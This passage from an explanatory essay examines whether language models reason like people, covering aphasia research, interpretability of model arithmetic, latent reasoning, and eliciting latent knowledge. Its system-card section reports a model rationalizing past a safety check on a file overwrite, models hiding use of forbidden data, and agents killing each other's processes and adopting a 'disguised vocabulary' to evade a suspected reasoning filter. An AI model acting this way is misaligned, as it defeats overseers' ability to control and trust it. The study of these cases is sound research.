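Brain damage provides a stronger test because it can show whether people need the language areas at all to think. A stroke can leave someone with severe aphasia, unable to produce or understand any but the simplest language. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia who can still solve mathematical problems, make plans, reason about causes and understand what someone else is thinking. In an example from this research reported by The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia who see 123 followed by 321 can recognize that 456 should be followed by 654.

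Some deaf children have almost no language for years because their hearing parents don't know how to sign. This harms them, and some of their reasoning develops late, but they can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language. So people can reason with very little language, and fluent language doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

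Formal logic seemed the best remaining candidate for thought that depends on language, because logical arguments are structured much like sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought...*. In one task, people saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to guess the rule. In another, they judged arguments about colored blocks, some much harder than others. Half of these arguments used invented words, so that people could not rely on what they knew about blocks.

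The harder arguments produced no more activity in the language network than the easier ones. Guessing rules did produce a small but reliable increase of 0.26 on the scanner's scale, compared with 1.55 for reading sentences instead of made-up words. The language network may therefore play a minor part in finding rules, but most of the extra activity was elsewhere.

Kean and colleagues also tested two patients with profound aphasia. Neither could reliably work out who did what in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". One found 19 of 25 number rules and the other found 39 of 40, both within the normal range. On a test of visual patterns, they scored about two standard deviations above the average for their ages. Two patients are a small sample, but even one clear case is a serious problem for the claim that adults need grammar to reason logically. However, both patients had used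 language for decades before their injuries, so their results can't show whether someone could learn logic without language.

### The case for language in thought

In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) object to the idea of a language network, replying to a companion review by Fedorenko and two colleagues. They call the scanning method circular because it picks out areas that respond to language and then tests those same areas for that response. They also argue that averaging over many words and tasks hides language processing in the rest of the brain. If they are right, a person may be using language even when the "language network" shows little activity.

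Their objection is weaker against the evidence from aphasia. The patients' undamaged tissue may still have processed some language, but not enough for them to understand a sentence about a diver and a dolphin, yet they could still do the logic.

Other objections come from behavior. Patients with worse aphasia often do worse on reasoning tests. Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas used for reasoning, so the same stroke often damages both. Repeating words can also make people worse at tasks that involve no language. Kean and colleagues reply that many of these experiments didn't compare it with an equally difficult non-verbal distraction, and that repeating syllables mostly occupies the areas that control and perceive speech. Still, inner speech seems to help people remember things that are easy to name and keep track of what they are meant to be doing.

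In *Talking to Ourselves*, Munroe goes further and argues that thinking with concepts sometimes has to take place in inner speech. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts and is not "for" communication. The linguist Noam Chomsky also rejects the view that language is for communication, according to The New York Times. Watumull argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, neither of which explains how the patients solved the problems.

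Most plausibly, language helps people learn, remember and organize their thoughts, but adults do much of their reasoning in some other form. Kean and colleagues suggest that words, digits and diagrams let people record the partial results of a calculation that happens elsewhere. A chain of thought does something similar for a model when it serves as working memory.

### What text leaves out

Text may record only the parts of their reasoning that people chose to write down. A published proof seldom includes the sketches, failed attempts or hunch that led to the right approach. An experienced mechanic may hear a noise and know which part has failed, but the repair manual lists only the checks.

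Fedorenko and colleagues argue that ambiguity makes language efficient, because speakers can leave out what their listeners already know. This also makes text an incomplete record of thought, often missing the steps that everyone takes for granted. A model has to fill in those steps with whatever method it learns in training.

This evidence also weakens the fear that reasoning without words must be inhuman, since people may often reason that way themselves. But a model's wordless reasoning may still not resemble a person's. People's non-verbal reasoning develops in similar brains, with similar bodies and childhoods, while a model's develops in a network that predicts text. People can't read each other's wordless thoughts, so they guess at them from what they would think in the same situation, and such guesses may be wrong for a model.

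People may not have a single way of reasoning for a model to match. Kean and colleagues found that guessing rules engaged the brain's multiple demand network, whereas judging arguments engaged different areas. They leave open whether people reason with mental pictures, with templates from past experience or with something more like small computer programs.

### How models add two numbers

The premise that models learn the reasoning in their training text is easier to test, because researchers can look inside a model while it works. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). It divided the model's activations into features, patterns that each respond to something recognizable, and traced how they influenced one another.

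"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path worked out only the last digit, which is 5 whenever a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model combined the two results to get 95.

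When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in school. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until it predicted the right answers.

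This model learned from human text how people describe addition, but not the method they use. One likely reason is that people rarely write out the working for sums this small. Most texts give only the question and the answer, so a model can learn any method that produces the right answer.

The model also used its addition features in places where a person might not think to add. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It also helped to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

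### Addition on a circle

Other models represent numbers so that adding them resembles turning the hands of a clock. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0% right, and GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B each got about 80%.

They found that a model's hidden state for a number *a* fits this formula well:

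*h*(*a*) = *C* × *B*(*a*)

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*₄), sin(2π*a*/*T*₄)]

The periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry in *B* is the number itself. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a clock hand that goes around once every *T* units. The matrix *C* converts these nine values into the much longer list that the model uses. A point that rises along a line while going around a circle traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalized helix.

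A model can add numbers on such circles by adding their angles. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the circle with a period of 100, the numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

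Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this through GPT-J's layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices to the last position in the text. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer.

To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a different sum and replaced its hidden state for one number with the fitted helix for the corresponding number in the original sum. This raised the score for the original answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the actual hidden state from the original sum and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix therefore captures most of the information the model uses for addition. The helix worked less well for integer division and multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

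Researchers don't fully agree on how models do arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge a rival account in which models use many narrow rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons. But a third investigation, Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, also found circles. It describes a module that adds 6 and 8 by finding the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, all at the same time, and combining the results (0, 4 and 4) into an answer.

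The circles may be compatible with the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circle with a period of 10 represents the last digit, and the straight line and the circle with the longer period could supply the rough size. Neither method is what children learn in school.

Yet the way people write numbers seems to have influenced how the models represent them, even though it did not determine how they add. Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit base ten, and a model trained on the texts of a society that counted in twelves would probably have different ones. The method is interpretable, since researchers could describe its steps and test them, though addition is among the simplest kinds of reasoning. All of these models are ordinary transformers that did the sums within a single forward pass, so a model doesn't need continuous thoughts or loops to develop its own methods.

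### Reasoning that people would recognize

In other cases, a model's hidden steps are much closer to a person's. In the Transformer Circuits Thread study, researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When told to ask about one other symptom, the model chose visual disturbances.

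Before the model chose which symptom to ask about, features for the patient's pregnancy and symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question never mentioned. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, the main alternative diagnosis, were active at the same time. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms that would help confirm preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead asked about a loss of appetite, which fits the alternative diagnosis.

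This is roughly how doctors reason when they list possible causes and look for a finding that would tell them apart. Medical writing often spells out that process, from symptoms to possible diagnoses to the next test, but people rarely write out the steps they use for small sums. This difference may explain why the model reasoned as people do in one case but not the other, though two case studies can't establish that.

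The researchers chose a textbook case, and the model's reasoning was less clear in harder ones. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell whether it had compared heart failure with other diagnoses or had some other reason for choosing such an alarming symptom. They also found that the model often used many rules of thumb in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

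### Errors that people would recognize

Models also make some mistakes that look human. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about a less famous scientist, it said it could not confidently name one.

The model answered without knowing the answer because its features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features that are normally active when it receives a question. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to do this. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features, the model declined to answer. People make a similar mistake when a topic sounds so familiar that they assume they understand it. But the likeness may be superficial. The tendency to decline comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the model may have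 learned this error without copying it from people.

More recent examples of familiar human behavior come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. When a safety check blocked Mythos 5 from overwriting a file because nobody had authorized it, the model reasoned that its existing instructions covered the file "less explicitly". Anthropic also found that its models became less likely to admit using forbidden data when the use was described as cheating.

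Mythos 5 sometimes stopped a task early without mentioning fatigue or a limited token budget, though its activations indicated one of these as the reason. A token budget does limit a model, but repeated use doesn't wear out its weights, so the fatigue most likely comes from training on text written by people who get tired. If so, the model has inherited a human pattern that is active in its hidden states even when it doesn't appear in its words. However, some of Anthropic's tools describe activations in English, which could make an internal state sound more human than it is.

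Making the same mistakes as people is generally weaker evidence of human-like reasoning than using similar internal steps. A model can reproduce a human error just by imitating text that contains it, without making it for the same reason. The diagnosis case is more persuasive because the researchers changed one step and saw the expected change in the next.

### When written reasoning drifts

The last premise is that having to write in words keeps a model's reasoning close to human patterns. This premise is most likely to fail when developers train the model further with reinforcement learning, after it has learned to predict text. If the rewards depend only on the final answer, the model keeps writing its steps in ordinary language only because it learned to do so earlier.

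Anthropic looked for such problems in a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5. Earlier Claude models summarized them, and researchers read the summaries and some of the transcripts. The most notable finding was that the model's reasoning became illegible during long attempts at a task in a few training environments. The model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to a more normal style just before it used a tool or replied to a person.

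The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model began in understandable language, but in most of the long attempts its writing gradually became incomprehensible. The published example is a dense chain of card symbols, arrows and abbreviations joined by hyphens, with rows of skulls, a German swear word and a long scream in capital letters.

Parts of the passage are less alien than they look. An arrow from the king of clubs to "t2" probably means moving that card to the second column, and the skulls seem to mark dead ends. Much of the passage is about which cards are blocking others and whether there is a free space for them, which a human player would also think about. It resembles someone's private working notes. In this example, the language seems to have drifted further from human norms than the reasoning has, but nobody can be sure about the unreadable parts.

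Anthropic describes the reasoning of the finished model, Mythos 5, as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, but almost completely illegible only on rare occasions. People who tried the model before its release also complained of dense writing. Despite this density, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

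In a separate incident, a model changed its wording on purpose. A faulty setup had placed several Mythos 5 agents in the same workspace, where they began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for forbidden keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic observed this only once, but it shows that a model can change what its words mean when it has a reason to.

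These are observations from training, and Anthropic did not run a controlled experiment to find the cause. The pattern fits the explanation that rewarding right answers makes a model less likely to keep to ordinary language. The drift was worst in long stretches that no one needed to read, and it usually ended when the text was about to go to a person or a tool. Other explanations are possible, such as small oddities building up as the model keeps reading its own output.

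Writing therefore keeps a model to a fixed vocabulary, but the model can come to use that vocabulary in its own way. The main advantage of written reasoning in this case was that Anthropic's reviewers could read it and notice that it was strange. A model's continuous thoughts could drift just as far while its transcript looked normal, and researchers would miss the drift unless they could decode those thoughts.

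### How much of the argument survives

Training on human text does not ensure that a model reasons as people do. The evidence suggests that a model is more likely to do so when the text spells out the steps people take and later training doesn't favor a different way of reasoning. This evidence comes mainly from a few case studies of simple tasks.

Whether latent reasoning is human-like probably depends more on what the model learned from and was later rewarded for than on whether its steps are in words. Ouro learned from trillions of tokens of text before anyone used its loops to solve problems, so its hidden reasoning should be about as human-like as an ordinary model's, which is human-like in some tasks and not in others. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts is at greater risk of reasoning unlike people if it goes through long reinforcement learning that rewards only its answers.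 It could drift as Mythos 5 did on the card puzzle, without even a fixed vocabulary to limit it. The extreme case is a system such as AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself and learned from no human games.

Developers can also keep some of the influence of human writing without making a model write out its reasoning. LOTUS does this by matching its hidden positions to written solutions during training.

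## Could reasoning without words take forms that people cannot follow?

LOTUS learns from written solutions, but much of a reasoning model's later training rewards only correct answers. If a model reasons in continuous thoughts during that training, the reward does not favor thoughts that people can read. Reasoning in vectors also makes more kinds of computation practical, and some may have no description short enough for a person to understand. A model could therefore learn to reason very effectively in ways that nobody can follow.

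The point about scoring describes how such training works, and Coconut's training didn't reward readable thoughts either. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a paper on detecting misaligned reasoning in such models, points out that continuous thoughts have no inherent interpretation as text. It attributes both their efficiency and the safety concern to this.

But even when training doesn't reward readable reasoning, it changes the concepts that a model took from human text only where a change improves the answers or happens by chance. Mythos 5's attempts at the card puzzle show that written reasoning can drift a long way. We can only guess how far continuous thoughts would drift, because Coconut, CODI and LOTUS are all small models that learned from written solutions.

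Mathematics supports the idea that some computations have no short description. A rule that takes five yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output must have an answer for each of the 32 input combinations, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Only about 4.2 million strings have fewer than 22 bits, so in any given language, fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description that short. Listing a rule's answers takes 32 bits, so most rules have no description much shorter than the full list.

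Training doesn't pick rules at random, though. A model has to answer questions it hasn't seen before, so it has to find regularities, which make shorter descriptions possible. The conjecture is that some of these descriptions would still be too long for a person to grasp, or would need concepts that people don't have. For example, a rule that summarizes an enormous amount of data might still have a million interacting conditions.

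### A search held in one vector

Researchers have proved that continuous thoughts allow at least one unusual kind of reasoning. Suppose a puzzle has five one-way roads, from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and E to F. A model starts at A and must identify which of two places it can reach, F or the unconnected G.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can solve puzzles like this by holding every place it has reached in a single vector. (This Zhu is not the one who led the work on Ouro.) After *i* steps, the continuous thought is:

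*t*ᵢ = (1/√|*V*ᵢ|) × Σ *u*ᵥ, summed over every place *v* in *V*ᵢ

*V*ᵢ is the set of places within *i* steps of the start, |*V*ᵢ| is how many there are, and *u*ᵥ is the embedding of place *v*. In other words, the model adds up the embeddings of all the places it has reached and scales the result to a length of 1. The proof puts the embeddings at right angles to one another, so each place has a separate weight in the total:

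| Steps taken | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The prompt lists each road as a start, an end and a marker. In the first layer, attention copies the start and end of each road onto its marker. The second layer compares the current thought with the start of every road. After one step, the thought contains B and C, so it matches the roads from B to D and from C to E, and attention adds D and E to it. A feed-forward network then removes the small weights left on other places and makes the remaining weights equal. At the end, the model answers with whichever of the two candidates has more weight in the thought. F has 0.41 and G has none, so it answers F.

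A model that reasons in words, naming one place at a time, has to pick a branch. It might go from A to B and then D, find no road out, and have to go back and try C, E and F. If it happens to choose C first, it reaches F in three steps, the same number the vector takes without having to guess.

In the theorem, the number of continuous thoughts needed is *D*, the diameter of the graph, which is the largest number of moves needed to get from any place to another that can be reached from it. The best known result for a fixed-depth transformer using written steps requires a number of steps proportional to *n*², where *n* is the number of places. For a graph with 1,000 places and a diameter of 10, that means ten continuous thoughts compared with on the order of a million written steps.

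This comparison may overstate the advantage. Zhu and colleagues did not prove that written reasoning needs that many steps, and they leave that to future work. The vector also has to be wide enough to give every place its own direction. The construction sets aside three spaces of that width in each vector, so a vector of 768 numbers, the size GPT-2 uses, could hold fewer than 256 places. The vector could be smaller if the directions were only nearly at right angles.

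People understand this search well. Computer science students learn it as breadth-first search, and a person could do it on paper by shading in each place as they reached it. The thought after two steps can be fully described by the list "A, B, C, D and E", even though it isn't a single line of argument. So a reasoning step can be easy to explain even when it's impossible to express as one train of thought.

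This example is easy to explain partly because the puzzle has a known list of places and the proof gives them all equal weight. In a small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on such puzzles, places that led toward the answer tended to get more weight. If a model gave D a weight of 0.6 and E only 0.2, a reader could tell that it favored D but not why. Harder problems have no such list. A model trying to prove a theorem might combine several half-formed approaches in one vector, and researchers would first have to find out what those approaches were.

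### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, using a neural network and a search through possible moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations. So a system can arrive at human concepts without human text, at least when it faces the same board, rules and goal as people.

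Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what AlphaZero knew about chess that people didn't. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in some position and compared it with a worse sequence that it had also considered. They then solved this problem:

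minimize ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every move *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's activations during the better and worse sequences, and *v* is the concept. The condition requires the better sequence to score at least as high on the concept as the worse one at every move. Minimizing ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, sets most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple. For concepts that describe something to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

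To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version that seldom chose AlphaZero's moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it found AlphaZero's moves in others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts, though the figure depends on which earlier version was trained.

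Schut and colleagues used a second filter to test for novelty. They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from the grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of all candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts without being told what they were. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

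| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterward. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept because it involves so few people. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped rule out these explanations.

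In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved it farther forward, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed, so White could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

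Every part of this plan is familiar to chess players, but the way the parts combine is surprising. Yet Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what this puzzle had in common with others based on the same concept. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. People can apparently learn to use some of a machine's concepts from examples before anyone can put them into words.

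The study is weaker evidence about ideas that people can't learn, because the researchers deliberately kept concepts that were easy to teach and searched only for simple directions in the activations. Some of the candidates they discarded may have been valuable but hard to learn, though others may have been noise. The method also relied on AlphaZero's search, which lists the alternatives it explored as ordinary chess moves. A series of continuous thoughts comes with no such readable list, so researchers would need another way to find concepts in it.

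Results from a different chess program are less encouraging. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from its activations whether a position illustrated a human concept such as control of the center. The best probes were about 80% to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18.

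Lomasov and colleagues conclude that models become more alien as they get better at chess, but their experiment compares layers within one model rather than stronger and weaker models. The last layers only need to produce a move, so they may discard information about the center that earlier layers have already used. The most flexible probe also did worse than the simplest one on every concept in ordinary chess, which suggests that the probes had too few training examples. The drop in later layers does show that human concepts found early in a computation may not be found later. This matters for latent reasoning, which adds many more layers of computation before any text appears.

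### A translator that repeats what people believe

If people can't read a model's thoughts directly, they could train a translator. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why such a translator might fail even when it appears to work. In the report's main thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

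Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. To predict that video, the AI must have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera, but the video doesn't show this. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra component that uses the AI's internal state to answer plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still there.

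The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters could pass this training. A direct translator converts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. They would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" as follows:

| What happens | What a person would conclude from the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
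|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | It is there | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first three cases, and the two reporters give identical answers to them, so training does not favor the direct translator. If the labelers make mistakes, training will favor the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces them.

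Christiano and colleagues proposed better training methods to fix the problem, then looked for ways each could fail. In one method, a person secretly tampers with the camera and labels the result, so the labels contain information the viewers lack. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a very careful viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.

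AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the vault AI might learn it much faster than anyone could explain it. Another proposal is for people to adopt the most accurate model of the world that a computer could find. That model might not contain anything corresponding to a diamond, in which case people could not use it to label examples.

Christiano and colleagues call this last problem an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI and people use different concepts to represent the world. Some mismatches are easy to handle. If the AI records what is at every point in space, a short program can search those points for the diamond and report whether it is in the vault. The problem is hard when nobody knows which combination of the AI's internal quantities corresponds to the diamond.

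Later proposals had similar problems. One was to reward reporters whose answers varied more with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator can ignore most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without translating the state, by using it as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible.

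These counterexamples show how a training method could fail in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues did not claim to know which reporter the training would find in practice, and in 2021 they saw little reason to believe the problem was insurmountable.

A translator for continuous thoughts could fail in the same way. Suppose it learns from sums for which people have written out the working. Given a model's thoughts about 36 + 59, it could describe the model's calculation, or ignore the thoughts and write out the method taught in schools. A reader might find the school method more convincing even if it misdescribed the model's calculation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's own account of its addition did.

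*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that an unreliable tool can lead people to monitor the wrong features and miss the computation that causes harm. It recommends treating continuous thoughts as "hidden computational states, not hidden explanations" until experiments show which parts affect the answer.

An honest reporter would still make oversight much easier. If the vault's owner knew that the diamond was gone, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. Similarly, people might be able to supervise a model whose reasoning they couldn't follow if they could get honest answers to a few plain questions about it.

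### Do capable networks represent the world in the same way?

Translation would be easier if capable networks tended to develop similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that they do. They reason that images and text both come from the same world, so networks that learn enough about either will converge on the same statistical model of that world.

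Their main measure is how much an item's nearest neighbors overlap between two models. Given a set of captioned pictures, a vision model converts each picture into a vector and a language model does the same with each caption. For each picture, the researchers find the *k* other pictures with the most similar vectors and the *k* other captions with vectors most similar to that of its own caption. If *k* is 10 and three of those captions belong to the 10 similar pictures, the score for that picture is 0.3. They average the scores over the whole set.

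Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Huh and colleagues suggest that each new task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a network that can do many tasks has fewer options left. They also cite evidence that networks resemble the brain in how they represent images, which makes the idea more relevant to human understanding.

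According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Several popular measures give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have many more chances to match by luck.

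To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, measured how similar the networks still seemed, and counted only similarity above that level. The trend toward convergence largely disappeared from measures of overall structure. The networks still placed the same items close to each other, but differed in how close they placed them.

Chance affects the neighbor measure much less. Two unrelated networks would share, on average, *k*/(*n* − 1) of each item's *k* nearest neighbors in a set of *n* items, or 1% with ten neighbors and 1,001 items. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks come to agree on which things are neighbors.

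Researchers still disagree about what this convergence means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations, and that similar vectors don't prove that networks represent the same things.

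Even complete agreement about which things are neighbors would leave much of a model's reasoning unexplained, because two systems can represent things the same way and reason about them differently. The language models that add on circles, for example, use base ten as people do, but they add by a different method. Most tests of convergence compare how networks represent a picture or a sentence, while latent reasoning is a sequence of changes to a hidden state. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored even for models that predict how an action changes a situation.

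### Are most neurons already understandable?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a different reason for optimism. Many researchers have believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they have too few neurons to give each concept its own. This is also called superposition, but it is unrelated to the parallel search described by Zhu and colleagues. One famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If such mixtures are arbitrary, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can understand the network, usually by training a second network to do it.

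In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread this evidence. He had helped find an early circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron used that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car there. He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model that was the source of many early examples, with ordinary design improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the improved version, which had the same size and training data.

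Cammarata reports similar progress with language models. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, he estimates that about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

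He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that, during training, start to detect new things related to what they already detect. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these responses were unrelated, but its development shows that "diy" connects them.

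If Cammarata is right, even a model's wordless computation has parts that people can name, which would weaken the fear that anything outside language must be impossible to understand. But his percentages depend on judgments about what counts as one job and how much attention to pay to a neuron's weak activations, and he warns against relying on a single score. In a model the size of Qwen3-32B, 2% to 4% is also tens of thousands of neurons, and nobody knows whether they include the ones that matter most for difficult reasoning.

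Knowing what each neuron does is also only a start, just as a reader can know every word in a long proof and still not follow it. Cammarata wants researchers to study how neurons work together in circuits, which would get closer to an explanation. In a looped model, they would have to follow the same neurons through several passes, and a neuron could contribute to a different step each time. In a model with a thousand continuous thoughts, they would have to find out which earlier thoughts each new one depended on and what information came from them. They might understand every step and still be unable to summarize the whole chain.

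## What have experiments found inside latent reasoning models?

Researchers have begun to study chains of continuous thoughts in small models. The chains are typically about six thoughts long. Researchers can often decode steps that a pupil would recognize when the models solve school mathematics problems, but they have found that the thoughts often make no difference to the answer in logic puzzles.

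Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined Coconut and CODI. They used each method to train GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B, with six thoughts per problem. The problems were school mathematics from GSM8k, the ProsQA puzzles, and PrOntoQA, an easier set of puzzles about similar invented categories.

### Does the model use its thoughts?

Decoding a thought is of little use if the thought doesn't affect the model's answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore made each model answer after zero to five thoughts and compared that answer with the one it gave after all six. They did the same with models that reason in writing, removing whole steps. The table shows the average share of the reasoning that each model needed before its answer stopped changing.

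| Model | GSM8k | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written steps | 99.3% | 47.1% | 97.7% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 53.6% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, written steps | 90.6% | 54.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Coconut | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, CODI | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models had nearly always reached an answer before their first thought. A second test replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which removes anything specific to the problem. This changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.2 points, but in mathematics it lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Coconut on Llama and by 25.0 to 31.5 points for the other three models.

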